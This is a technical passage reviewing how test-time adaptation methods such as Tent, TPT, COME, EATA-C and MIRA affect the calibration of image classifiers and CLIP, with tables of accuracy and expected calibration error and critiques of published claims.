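Chen, Wang and colleagues raised an early complaint about calibration in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), writing that optimizing entropy directly disrupts calibration on the new data. Two of them, Dequan Wang and Trevor Darrell, had also worked on Tent. Their method, AdaContrast, trains on pseudo-labels that it first corrects by a vote among similar images, and adds a loss that pulls together different views of the same image. They reported better calibration than SHOT, an older method that combines entropy minimization with pseudo-labels. The comparison is weak evidence about typical deployed networks, because they trained the initial model with label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of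 each training label over all classes. Such a model starts out less confident, so its predictions can sharpen more before it becomes overconfident.

Nam and colleagues measured the most dramatic result for a single stream, a tripling of calibration error with Tent on Gaussian noise. Their comparison of the first and last models isolates the effect of the entropy steps only if the first model already normalized with batch statistics. The steady rise across windows is better evidence that the entropy steps increased the error, because it continued long after any switch to batch statistics would have taken effect. The result covers only one corruption. Their ECE tables cannot be used to check the other fourteen, because they list only outputs that a calibration method has already corrected.

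In their appendix, they also computed Tent's calibration error separately for right and wrong predictions at each level of corruption severity on CIFAR-10-C. Both errors rose with severity. For right predictions, every bin has 100% accuracy, so the ECE is 1 minus the mean confidence. For wrong predictions, the ECE is the mean confidence. So as corruption got worse, the adapted model became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong. Lowering its confidence on all predictions would fix only the second problem.

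The ranked-entropy paper reports ECE for several methods, using a ViT-B/16 on the sequence of 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. This network has no batch statistics to recompute, so the whole change from the unadapted model comes from the learned updates.

| Method | Error (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.8 | 5.3 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 12.6 |
| SAR | 45.2 | 10.3 |
| ViDA | 43.4 | 14.6 |
| Ranked entropy minimization | 39.2 | 8.7 |

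Tent raised accuracy by 4.8 points but more than doubled ECE. Han and colleagues describe a consistent trend in which ECE increases as a model outperforms the unadapted one. The trend holds between adapted and unadapted models, but not among the four adapted models. Their own method has the lowest error and the lowest ECE of the four, and SAR beats Tent on both. So ECE doesn't seem to rise by a fixed amount for each point of accuracy gained.

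ViDA has the highest ECE in the table, although it does not minimize entropy. It trains one copy of the model to match the predictions of a slowly updated second copy, called the teacher. Training a model to match its own earlier predictions can also sharpen them, so avoiding entropy losses does not by itself prevent overconfidence.

Amin and Kim found something similar on Office-Home, a benchmark of images of everyday objects in four styles. Each cell below gives the entropy (in bits) and then the ECE (in points) they measured for an EfficientNet, a compact image network.

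| Method | Art | Clipart | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.99 / 31.33 | 1.00 / 28.18 | 0.57 / 19.40 |
| Tent | 0.78 / 32.81 | 0.63 / 30.49 | 0.42 / 20.65 |
| ETA | 0.77 / 33.41 | 0.63 / 32.19 | 0.41 / 21.36 |
| T3A | 0.25 / 43.30 | 0.26 / 36.66 | 0.14 / 22.45 |

The entropy steps increased calibration error, but most of this model's overconfidence was present before adaptation (first row). On the Art pictures, the unadapted model had an ECE of 31 points, and Tent added 1.5. ETA, a variant of EATA that skips uncertain and redundant inputs, did slightly worse than Tent in all three styles.

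T3A damaged calibration the most, although it has no loss function and takes no gradient steps. It stores the features of past test images that the model classified with low entropy, averages them for each class, and classifies new images by their inner product with these averages. Amin and Kim note that the method lowers entropy without targeting it. The damage may come from scale, because an average of feature vectors can be longer than the trained weights it replaces, and longer vectors give larger logits. On the fourth style, ordinary photographs, the unadapted model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.24 points. T3A raised the entropy on these images from 0.01 to 0.08 bits, but ECE still rose to 4.27 points.

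Amin and Kim offer two explanations for what they call over-certainty. The first is that the losses reduce entropy without constraint, which follows from the gradient in the previous section. The second is the use of entropy to decide which inputs are reliable. In their two-class example, one image has logits 0.92 and 0.00, so it barely resembles either class, and another has logits 6.1 and 6.5, so it resembles both. The softmax depends only on the difference between logits, so the entropy is 0.86 bits for the first image and 0.97 for the second, and a filter that prefers low entropy would select the first for adaptation. Amin and Kim add that lower entropy improves calibration in some cases, though they found the result still worse than it could be.

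### Calibration of adapted CLIP models

CLIP starts out better calibrated, and adaptation worsens its calibration more. Sheng and colleagues built a benchmark that runs many adaptation methods with the same CLIP weights, the prompt "a photo of a" and a fixed order of images. Unlike most papers that report calibration after adaptation, theirs proposes no remedy, so they had less reason to make the problem look large. The table gives results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The first two columns are averages over ten datasets of specific subjects, such as pets, cars and textures. The last is an average over ImageNet and four shifted variants.

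| Method | Accuracy, ten datasets (%) | ECE, ten datasets | ECE, ImageNet and variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.84 | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| TPT | 57.80 | 11.30 | 16.44 |
| C-TPT | 57.37 | 6.61 | 12.01 |
| DynaPrompt | 56.72 | 7.42 | 12.27 |
| TDA | 58.10 | 9.21 | 11.53 |
| MTA | 56.82 | 12.20 | 20.95 |
| TPS | 56.86 | 21.16 | 36.50 |
| ECALP | 59.38 | 32.21 | 52.95 |

All the methods that Sheng and colleagues tested for calibration had a higher ECE than unadapted CLIP on both averages. They attribute this to the methods' pursuit of accuracy, which leads to overly high probabilities. They call the deterioration modest for some methods, including R-TPT, a variant of TPT that minimizes the entropy of each view separately. That seems to understate the deterioration for R-TPT, whose ECE on the ten datasets was 11.32, about twice that of unadapted CLIP.

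ECALP has the best accuracy in the table and by far the worst calibration. It links test images and class prompts in a graph and spreads label information along the links, without using an entropy loss. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, ECALP's accuracy was 22.3% and its ECE was 75.8 points. A model with the same accuracy and a confidence of 1 on every image would have an ECE of 77.7 points, so ECALP's probabilities were practically useless there. Unadapted CLIP was also poorly calibrated on that dataset, with an ECE of 21.3 points.

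*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on the same 15 datasets with a larger image encoder, ViT-B/16. The methods were TPT, TPS, TDA, DPE and DLAE. DPE refines average vectors for the classes in both the image and text spaces, and DLAE adjusts the logits. This table gives averages separately for the four shifted ImageNet variants and for the other eleven datasets, which include ImageNet itself.

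| Method | Accuracy, variants (%) | ECE, variants | Accuracy, other eleven (%) | ECE, other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 57.19 | 4.97 | 64.03 | 4.27 |
| TPT | 59.80 | 12.09 | 65.44 | 9.31 |
| TPS | 63.23 | 28.47 | 66.07 | 24.29 |
| TDA | 58.51 | 10.93 | 66.40 | 7.47 |
| DPE | 63.87 | 22.37 | 69.90 | 17.24 |
| DLAE | 64.09 | 21.47 | 70.91 | 13.43 |

Average accuracy rose in every case, but so did average ECE, from 4.3–5.0 points to 7.5–28.5 points. In an extreme case, TPS on the EuroSAT dataset of satellite images raised accuracy from 42.0% to 44.6% and ECE from 7.2 to 49.0 points.

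### Inputs whose predicted class did not change

An increase in ECE after adaptation could come from inputs whose predicted class changed, or from sharper predictions of the same class. To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues kept only the images for which the adapted and unadapted models predicted the same class. Accuracy on these images is the same before and after by construction, so any change in the signed gap comes entirely from confidence. On ImageNet-A they found:

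| Measurement | TPT | TPS | TDA | DPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images with unchanged class (%) | 82.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 61.2 |
| Rise in confidence (points) | 12.9 | 29.7 | 8.8 | 29.5 |
| Rise in ECE (points) | 10.5 | 20.3 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| Fall in entropy | 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.35 | 1.21 |

TPT kept the same predicted class for 83% of ImageNet-A images, and its mean confidence in these predictions rose by 13 points while their accuracy stayed the same. Overall accuracy rose from 47.83% to 52.01%, with the whole gain of 4.2 points coming from the other 17% of images. The unchanged predictions alone raised mean confidence over the full dataset by 10.7 points, so the signed gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown by 6.5 points even if confidence on the other images had stayed the same.

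ECE rose by less than confidence for all four methods, and by much less for TPS and DPE. The two increases would have been equal if the unadapted model had been overconfident in every bin. The difference suggests that unadapted CLIP was underconfident on some of these images, and that part of the added confidence corrected this. That is plausible, since images that keep their predicted class through adaptation are probably easier than average. The test therefore shows that adaptation raises confidence even when the predicted class stays the same, but it doesn't show that all of the added confidence is error.

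Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the drop in entropy predicts the damage to calibration. For each input, they subtracted the entropy before adaptation from the entropy after it, then divided by log K to make datasets with different numbers of classes comparable. Across methods and datasets, larger average drops went with larger increases in ECE. Within ImageNet-A, they sorted the images whose entropy fell by the size of the drop. For every method, the larger the drop, the more the gain in confidence exceeded the gain in accuracy. Images whose entropy did not fall showed no consistent pattern.

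Some of this is arithmetic, because when the predicted class stays the same, lower entropy nearly always means higher confidence, and accuracy cannot change. The empirical finding is that the predictions that did change class did not add enough correct answers to offset the higher confidence. The entropy drop is useful in practice because measuring it needs no labels. An operator who keeps the unadapted CLIP model running alongside the adapted one can compute it for each image, and Jiang and colleagues base a post-hoc correction, ZAEC, on it. However, the drop cannot distinguish harmful sharpening from useful sharpening, and CLIP provides several examples of the useful kind.

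### Datasets on which adaptation improved calibration

TPT lowered ECE on 3 of the 11 datasets outside the shifted variants. ECE fell from 4.45 to 2.73 on pet breeds, from 4.45 to 1.87 on car models, and from 5.07 to 3.56 on Caltech101, a collection of common objects. Accuracy on pets and Caltech101 hardly moved, so the improvement on those two must come from changes in confidence. TPT probably helped because unadapted CLIP was underconfident on these datasets. Jiang and colleagues confirm this for Caltech101, where accuracy exceeded confidence in most bins. DPE raised confidence on Caltech101 and cut ECE to 1.69.

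Accuracy before adaptation doesn't predict which datasets will be better calibrated afterward. Unadapted CLIP had almost the same accuracy on cars (65.6%) as on UCF101, a dataset of human actions (65.1%), but TPT improved calibration on cars and raised ECE on UCF101 from 3.06 to 11.08. Whether the unadapted model is overconfident or underconfident matters more than its accuracy, and finding that out requires labels.

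Confidence can also rise together with accuracy. On EuroSAT, TDA raised accuracy from 42.0% to 55.2% and lowered ECE slightly, from 7.22 to 6.30. On the same images, TPS raised accuracy by 2.6 points and ECE by 42, so the effect of adaptation on calibration depends heavily on the method.

### Why reports of TPT's ECE differ

Published averages of TPT's ECE differ because they cover different datasets, and they agree when the datasets match. Jiang and colleagues report 9.3 over ImageNet and the ten specialized datasets, 12.1 over the four shifted variants, and 11.6 over those variants plus ImageNet. Their results and those of Sheng and colleagues can be regrouped to allow comparison on the same datasets.

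| Datasets | Image encoder | Unadapted ECE | TPT's ECE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialized datasets | ViT-B/16 (Jiang and colleagues) | 4.5 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Ten specialized datasets | ResNet-50 (Sheng and colleagues) | 5.7 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet and four variants | ViT-B/16 (Jiang and colleagues) | 4.4 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet and four variants | ResNet-50 (Sheng and colleagues) | 6.1 | 16.4 | 10.4 |

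TPT adds roughly 5 points of calibration error on the specialized datasets and 7 to 10 on the ImageNet family. The error increases in both studies, but they use different image encoders and possibly different bins and augmentation, so no single cause explains the remaining differences. An ECE for TPT is useful only when reported with the datasets, the encoder and the unadapted model's ECE on the same images.

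Negative log-likelihood reflects both accuracy and calibration, so comparing TPT with unadapted CLIP on this score would show whether TPT's gain in accuracy outweighs its loss in calibration. Jiang and colleagues report 1.67 for TPT and 1.65 for TDA on the ImageNet family, but their table has no row for unadapted CLIP, so it doesn't allow that comparison.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from the entropy loss

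TPS uses the same entropy loss as TPT, but it learns shifts of the text features instead of changing a prompt that all classes share. TPS had an ECE of 21.2 against TPT's 11.3 on Sheng and colleagues' ten datasets, and 28.5 against 12.1 on the shifted variants in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The loss alone therefore does not determine how overconfident a model becomes. A shared prompt may leave less freedom to pull one class's text features toward the image, but neither study tests this explanation.

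Methods without an entropy loss also sharpen predictions. TDA stores features of earlier test images with their predicted classes and uses this cache to adjust later predictions, without gradient steps. It raised confidence by 8.8 points on the ImageNet-A images whose predicted class did not change. MTA computes a weighted average of the image features from augmented views, and its ECE was higher than TPT's on both of Sheng and colleagues' averages. Like T3A and ViDA on image streams, these methods build on the model's own outputs, either by storing its predicted classes or by giving more weight to the views that agree. Removing the entropy term therefore does not guarantee calibration, and any adapted CLIP model needs to be compared with its unadapted copy.

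## Changing the loss that adapts the model

T3A, ViDA and TDA produce overconfident predictions without an entropy loss, so removing the entropy term is not enough to prevent overconfidence. The replacement loss also has to stop confidence from rising. Most of the losses below do this with a second prediction for the same image, made by a thinned-out network or from other crops. COME instead uses the size of the model's own logits, and it needs the smallest change to Tent's code.

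### COME: reserving probability for "I don't know"

COME stands for conservatively minimizing entropy. Zhang and colleagues take its central idea from subjective logic, a formalism for reasoning with incomplete evidence. The model's output becomes an "opinion" with one entry for each of the K classes and one more for uncertainty. From the logits $z_k$, compute

$$\alpha_k = \exp(\max(z_k,0)), \qquad S=\sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad b_k=\frac{\alpha_k-1}{S}, \qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

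The belief masses $b_k$ and the uncertainty mass u add up to 1. The loss is the entropy of the whole opinion:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\log b_k - u\log u$$

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the belief masses are 0.575, 0.155 and 0, and u is 0.270. The class probabilities are $\alpha_k/S$, which equal the softmax probabilities when the logits are non-negative. Here they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss falls when mass concentrates on one class, as with ordinary entropy, but also when mass concentrates on u, which moves the class probabilities toward equality.

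The definitions imply that class k has probability $b_k + u/K$, so confidence can't exceed $1-u+u/K$. With u at 0.270 and three classes, the ceiling is 0.82. But nothing so far prevents u from shrinking. In pre-trained models, the leading class's belief is usually much larger than u, so a gradient step on this loss mostly raises that belief further. Zhang and colleagues therefore require u to stay within a tolerance δ of its value under the unadapted model.

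Checking this directly would take a second copy of the model, so they use a shortcut. Before computing the loss, the code divides the logit vector by its length and multiplies it by the same length, now treated as a constant. The logits keep their values, but the gradient g loses its component along them:

$$g \;\rightarrow\; g - \frac{g\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert^2}\,z$$

Keeping the length of the logit vector fixed stops the model from lowering entropy by multiplying all logits by a constant, though it can still turn the vector toward one class. With the ordinary entropy loss and logits of 2, 1 and 0, a step of size 1 raises confidence from 0.665 to 0.731 under this constraint and to 0.752 without it. The difference after one step is small, but the fixed length also limits how high confidence can go. With three logits and a length of 2.24, confidence can't exceed 0.89. With 1,000 classes, the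 limit is 0.29 for length 6, 0.75 for length 8 and 0.96 for length 10. The model therefore can't become very confident on images that produce small logits.

Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem that bounds confidence by

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\bigl(-K/(u_0-\delta)\bigr)},$$

where $u_0$ is the unadapted model's uncertainty mass. This bound has no practical force. Since $u_0$ is at most 1, the exponent for 1,000 classes is −1,000 or lower, and the bound is indistinguishable from 1. The proof also uses the logarithm of S where the definition of u has S itself. The ceiling $1-u+u/K$ follows from the definitions and is much tighter.

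The shortcut holds the logit length constant at the current model's value, not the unadapted model's, so the length can drift as updates change shared parameters. The ceilings are also too high if the unadapted model is already overconfident, because its logits are too long from the start. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation. The published pseudo-code for COME omits the cut-off at zero and the parentheses around exp(x) − 1.

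### What COME changed in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss in existing methods with their own, COME, and kept the other settings. They used a ViT-B transformer with batches of 64, and measured accuracy and a false-positive rate. This rate is the share of correct predictions that get flagged when the threshold catches 95% of wrong predictions and unknown-class inputs, so lower is better. The first version of their paper contains averages for three test conditions: ImageNet-C at the highest severity with a fresh model for each corruption, the same corruptions in sequence without resets, and an equal mix of mildly noisy ImageNet images and unknown-class inputs. Each cell gives the result with the original loss and then with COME.

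| Method | Accuracy, fresh model | False-positive rate | Accuracy, no resets | False-positive rate | Accuracy, unknown classes mixed in | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 39.8 | 67.5 | 39.8 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| Tent | 52.8 → 61.2 | 70.1 → 66.5 | 59.8 → 63.2 | 71.8 → 67.1 | 68.6 → 71.0 | 68.3 → 61.6 |
| EATA | 62.1 → 64.5 | 65.1 → 63.8 | 65.2 → 66.3 | 70.3 → 66.7 | 68.8 → 72.1 | 68.4 → 59.7 |
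| SAR | 54.2 → 64.2 | 66.7 → 63.8 | 30.4 → 65.1 | 80.8 → 65.7 | 66.6 → 71.9 | 67.6 → 62.6 |

Tent raised accuracy in all three settings, but its false-positive rate was higher than the unadapted model's. COME's false-positive rate was slightly lower than the unadapted model's on the corrupted images and much lower on the mixture with unknown classes.

Some of COME's largest gains come from preventing a collapse. It raised Tent's accuracy on snow from 10.5% to 58.4%. Snow and frost account for about two thirds of Tent's average gain with fresh models, and the average gain on the other 13 corruptions is 3.5 points. SAR's rise from 30.4% to 65.1% comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues switched off SAR's mechanism for detecting collapse and resetting the model. The headline improvements in the paper's abstract come from the same test, which is weak evidence of how much COME would help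 SAR as its users would run it.

COME helped more with unknown classes than with telling right answers from wrong ones under mild noise. When Zhang and colleagues removed the unknown-class inputs from the mixture, adding COME to Tent raised the false-positive rate from 63.2% to 64.7%, although it improved accuracy by 1.7 points. The benefit also depended on the base method. With CoTTA, which trains the model to match a slowly updated copy of itself, COME raised the false-positive rate on photographs of unfamiliar species from 69.5% to 73.5%.

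The false-positive rate depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so a model can have a low rate and still be badly calibrated. The main experiments do not include ECE, but a plot of confidence on noisy images mixed with unknown classes gives indirect evidence about calibration. With plain entropy minimization, nearly all inputs got a confidence close to 100%, while with COME the wrong predictions had visibly lower confidence. That rules out the worst kind of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

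An ablation with Tent shows which part does the work:

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 52.8 | 10.6 | 70.2 |
| Opinion entropy only | 52.7 | 10.4 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary entropy, fixed logit length | 60.9 | 25.5 | 68.0 |
| Opinion entropy, fixed logit length | 61.2 | 51.7 | 67.3 |

The fixed length gave nearly all of the average gain on its own, and the uncertainty mass had no effect without it. Both were needed only to avoid collapse on the worst corruption. Someone who already runs Tent could therefore get most of the average gain by fixing the length, which takes one extra line of code.

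COME needs no extra forward or backward passes, but its settings matter. A multiplier τ scales the logits inside the loss, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a smaller τ for users who want more conservative confidence. On Gaussian noise, however, cutting τ from 1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 38.5%. Giving the uncertainty term 80 times its normal weight raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.2%, but a weight of 150 reduced it to 10.6%. An operator without labels cannot predict where accuracy will drop like this, so the defaults are safer.

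### EATA-C: agreement with a random sub-network

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, separate two reasons for a low confidence. The model may lack knowledge that adaptation could supply, or the image may be so corrupted that nobody could be sure. Entropy minimization raises confidence in both cases. EATA-C keeps the sample filter from EATA and replaces its loss. For each batch it does the following:

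1. The full network classifies every image, without computing gradients. The user gets these predictions.
2. The filter drops images with entropy above $0.4\log K$ and images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier ones.
3. A random sub-network classifies the remaining images. Stochastic depth, a technique that skips whole layers at random, produces the sub-network, with a drop ratio of 0.2 for ImageNet.
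4. A consistency loss pulls the sub-network's prediction toward the full network's.
5. If both predict the same class, the method also lowers the entropy of the sub-network's prediction. If they disagree, it raises it.
6. A penalty holds back changes to parameters that matter for ordinary images.

With $\hat y$ for the full network's prediction and $\hat y_{sub}$ for the sub-network's, the consistency loss is

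$$L_c = D_{KL}\bigl(\hat y_{sub},\,\hat y_{fuse}\bigr), \qquad \hat y_{fuse}=\frac{\hat y+(1-p)\,\hat y_{sub}}{2-p},$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and p is a constant. The target mixes in some of the sub-network's own prediction because matching the full network exactly would be hard. Gradients flow only through the sub-network. The whole objective for an image that passes the filter is

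$$L = L_c + \alpha\, C\, H(\hat y_{sub}) + \beta R,$$

with C = 1 if the two predicted classes agree and C = −1 if they differ. R is the penalty on parameter changes.

The consistency loss is zero whenever the two predictions match, whatever their confidence. If both networks give "truck" a probability of 0.6, the consistency loss has no gradient, whereas the entropy loss would keep pushing that probability toward 1. The entropy term, whose sign changes, can still make the model more confident in a wrong class when both networks agree on it. The method relies on mistakes being less stable than correct answers when layers are removed.

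The table gives average accuracy (%) and ECE on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | ECE | Accuracy, ViT-B | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.88 | 12.64 | 39.84 | 7.48 |
| New statistics only | 33.70 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Tent | 43.11 | 8.46 | 53.92 | 8.78 |
| SAR | 43.96 | 10.29 | 58.15 | 9.30 |
| EATA | 48.36 | 14.28 | 62.57 | 14.63 |
| EATA-C | 49.48 | 5.74 | 66.65 | 5.14 |

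EATA-C cut EATA's calibration error by 60% on the ResNet and 65% on the transformer, and was more accurate than EATA on both. It was still worse calibrated on the ResNet than a model that only recomputed its normalization statistics, though far more accurate.

Tent's row is not directly comparable with the others, because Tan and colleagues reset Tent after each corruption type to keep it from collapsing, but ran SAR, EATA and EATA-C through all 15 types without a reset. They write that filtering unreliable samples gives EATA better calibration than Tent, and cite Gaussian noise on the ResNet, where ECE was 10.5 for EATA and 11.7 for Tent. Over all 15 corruptions, however, EATA's ECE was higher than Tent's on both networks. Running without resets may explain some of that difference, so the table doesn't show whether the filter helps calibration.

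A separate ablation reset the transformer before each corruption to compare the parts on equal terms. The consistency loss alone gave 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.3 points, while the entropy term with the changing sign alone gave 53.4% and 4.1 points. Together they reached 65.9% and 2.5 points, so most of the accuracy came from the consistency loss, and the entropy term improved calibration. The complete method adds a filter that saves computation but raises the ECE to 3.3 points.

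EATA-C has more requirements than COME. Tan and colleagues tested it on networks trained with stochastic depth, so those networks had already been trained with layers missing. Without such training, a network's sub-network predictions may be too poor to be useful. EATA-C also needs a small set of ordinary unlabelled images to estimate which parameters matter. The experiments used 2,000, although 500 were enough in a test with ImageNet-C. Tan and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.1 on the transformer, a hundred times EATA's value.

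For every 50,000 images, EATA-C made about 83,000 forward passes and 33,000 backward passes, compared with 50,000 of each for Tent. On one older graphics card, with a stricter filter, a run over 50,000 noisy images took 402 seconds with EATA-C, 518 with Tent and 346 with EATA.

### A certainty regularizer, an energy loss and a ranking loss

Amin and Kim's certainty regularizer addresses the weakness in their two-class example, where entropy did not reflect how small an image's logits were. It sets the confidence of each pseudo-label using both the entropy of the network's prediction and the length of the logit vector. The model then trains toward this softened label. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so it falls to zero when the prediction reaches the target's confidence. Plain entropy minimization instead keeps pushing confidence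 toward 1.

Softened labels can also lower confidence below its starting value, which COME's fixed length can't do reliably. This matters on data like Office-Home, where most of the overconfidence existed before adaptation. A loss that only prevents further sharpening would leave nearly all of that earlier overconfidence in place.

CRETTA, the contrastive method of Han, Yang and Kim, replaces entropy with energy. The energy of an input is

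$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k),$$

which is low when at least one logit is large. Energy does not depend on which class the model prefers, so it seems to avoid learning from uncertain predictions. Its gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $-p_k$, however, so lowering the energy of an image raises all its logits and raises the leading one most. At logits 2, 1 and 0, a descent step of size 1 on the energy takes confidence from 0.665 to 0.759, slightly more than an entropy step does. Something therefore has to push in the other direction. In a contrastive loss, only differences in energy between inputs count, so adding the same constant to every logit of every input brings no gain.

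Energy-based adaptation can fail as badly as Tent. When Zhang and colleagues ran TEA, an earlier energy method, on their transformer, it reached 8.9% accuracy on snow, against 24.5% without adaptation. On the benchmarks that Han, Yang and Kim used, Tent's entropy steps barely raised ECE, so a new loss has little miscalibration to correct. Any large advantage over the unadapted model there would come mostly from the new normalization statistics.

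Ranked entropy minimization, by Han, Na and Hwang, still uses entropy in the loss but constrains its order across progressively masked versions of an image. One loss term trains the model to give more heavily masked versions the same prediction as less masked ones. Another requires entropy to be lower when more of the image is visible. This order can hold at any overall level of entropy, so the ranking term does not push every prediction toward certainty. It also helps prevent collapse to one confident class for every image, because masking would then not change the entropy.

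In the earlier results on the sequence of 15 corruptions, the ranking slowed the loss of calibration but did not prevent it. Each level of masking requires another forward pass.

### MIRA: testing predictions with a noisy final layer

EATA-C removes layers to see whether a prediction holds up. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, add random noise to the weights of the final layer instead, which is cheaper because the rest of the network runs only once per batch. The noisy classifiers all reuse the same stored features. If $p^{(r)}$ is the prediction of noisy classifier r and $\bar p$ the average over R of them, the method computes

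$$\text{HE}=H(\bar p), \qquad \text{EH}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}H\bigl(p^{(r)}\bigr), \qquad \text{MI}=\text{HE}-\text{EH}.$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much the classifiers disagree. Suppose two noisy classifiers give the leading class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The average, which is the ordinary confidence, is 0.6, and MI is 0.21. If both had given the class 0.6, the confidence would be the same but MI would be zero.

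How much noise to add is a choice in itself. With too little, the classifiers never disagree, and with too much, they disagree about everything. MIRA tries several noise levels on each batch and takes the lowest one at which MI is a set fraction of the way up its range and the noisy classifiers still mostly predict the same class as their average. It then draws new noise at that level and takes a gradient step on

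$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i\,(\text{HE}_i+\gamma\,\text{EH}_i),$$

where B is the batch size and γ is 1 by default. The weight $w_i$ is larger for images with low MI and high average confidence. The final layer itself never changes.

The loss is still an entropy, so the weights only reduce the influence of fragile predictions. Kim and colleagues tested what each part adds, using a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-C:

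| Loss | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Mean negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 34.21 | 6.42 | 3.46 |
| Tent, entropy doubled | 36.60 | 7.34 | 3.29 |
| MI alone | 29.77 | 3.73 | 3.82 |
| HE + EH, no weights | 36.37 | 4.42 | 3.28 |
| HE + EH, full weights | 36.99 | 4.35 | 3.24 |

Doubling Tent's entropy loss raised accuracy but worsened calibration, while computing the entropy on noisy classifiers gave almost the same accuracy with a much lower ECE. The weights added 0.6 points of accuracy and hardly changed ECE, so the noise matters more than the reliability signal the method is named after. Minimizing MI alone produced the lowest ECE in the table but the worst negative log-likelihood, because the model became both unsure and inaccurate.

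MIRA can be added to other methods. In the next table, each cell gives the result without and then with it.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | ECE | Accuracy, ImageNet-C | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 67.84 → 68.69 | 6.93 → 4.52 | 36.62 → 39.45 | 4.78 → 3.61 |
| EATA | 65.37 → 68.47 | 5.59 → 3.99 | 40.02 → 43.18 | 5.49 → 5.33 |
| SAR | 67.55 → 68.61 | 6.30 → 5.00 | 36.72 → 39.28 | 3.55 → 2.90 |
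| ROID | 69.16 → 69.21 | 7.35 → 4.97 | 44.91 → 45.37 | 7.58 → 3.83 |

ROID is another adaptation method with its own sample weighting. ECE fell in all eight comparisons, although by only 0.16 points for EATA on ImageNet-C. When CLIP was adapted on a stream of CIFAR-100-C, MIRA lowered ECE from Tent's 48.1 points to 40.7, which is still far too high. Tent made ten updates per batch in that test, which probably explains much of the miscalibration.

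The method's calibration is sensitive to its settings. When Kim and colleagues varied the two thresholds that select the noise level on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy changed by only 0.16 points, but ECE ranged from 2.9 to 6.8. On ImageNet-C, trying fewer noise levels raised ECE by 4.3 points. An operator without labels could end up anywhere in these ranges, and the accuracy would look normal. On a ResNet-34, the method took 1.79 times as long to run as the unadapted model and used 3.72 times as much memory, compared with 1.21 and 2.21 times for Tent.

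### Prompt tuning toward a target built from the views

TPT adapts on crops but answers from the original image. To close this gap, Choi and colleagues proposed an objective in August 2026 that trains the original image's prediction directly:

$$L = D_{KL}(p_{aug}\,\|\,p) = -\sum_k p_{aug,k}\log p_k + \sum_k p_{aug,k}\log p_{aug,k}$$

Here $p$ is the prediction for the original image and $p_{aug}$ is a target built from the augmented views. The gradient with respect to the original image's logit $z_k$ is $p_k - p_{aug,k}$. If the model gives "crane" (the bird) a probability of 0.8 on the original image and the target gives it 0.6, the step lowers the confidence, whereas an entropy step would have raised it. The target also depends on the prompt, and gradients flow through it as well. The second sum is the negative entropy of the target, so minimizing it keeps the target from sharpening just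 because that makes it easier to match.

Before averaging, the method gives each view its own temperature, based on that view's confidence $c_i$:

$$T_i = T_{max} - (T_{max}-T_{min})\,c_i, \qquad T_{min}=0.1,\quad T_{max}=10$$

The procedure sharpens a view's prediction when CLIP's confidence is above 0.91 and flattens it when the confidence is lower. A view with confidence 0.95 gets a temperature of 0.6, while one with confidence 0.5 gets 5.05 and becomes much flatter. Flattened predictions barely favour any class, so the confident views determine which classes the target favours. If those views disagree, the average stays uncertain.

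Choi and colleagues used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and TPT's settings. The table gives averages for accuracy (%) and ECE.

| Method | Accuracy, ten specialized datasets | ECE | Accuracy, four ImageNet variants | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.41 | 4.67 | 57.18 | 5.04 |
| TPT | 64.62 | 11.67 | 59.95 | 11.99 |
| New objective | 65.71 | 3.65 | 59.64 | 3.55 |

The new objective kept most or all of TPT's accuracy and was better calibrated than unadapted CLIP on both averages, which none of the CLIP methods in the earlier benchmarks achieved. Two methods that keep TPT's entropy loss and add a penalty on the text features had ECEs of 5.32 and 4.46 on the ten datasets. The new objective was worse calibrated than unadapted CLIP on EuroSAT (ECE of 9.56 against 7.40) and on ImageNet itself (3.42 against 2.12).

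The new loss and the temperatures worked better together than either did alone. On the specialized datasets, ECE was 6.18 with the new loss alone, 8.70 with the temperatures and the old entropy loss, and 3.65 with the new loss and the temperatures combined. The combination works because it changes entropy differently for correct and wrong predictions. Entropy fell by about 0.25 for images that the adapted model classified correctly and rose by about 0.14 for those it got wrong, whereas entropy minimization had lowered both by almost the same amount. On texture photographs, mean confidence in wrong predictions was 0.355, far below its level after entropy minimization. The class favoured by the views differed from the original image's class in 4.2% of cases, about a fifth of the earlier rate.

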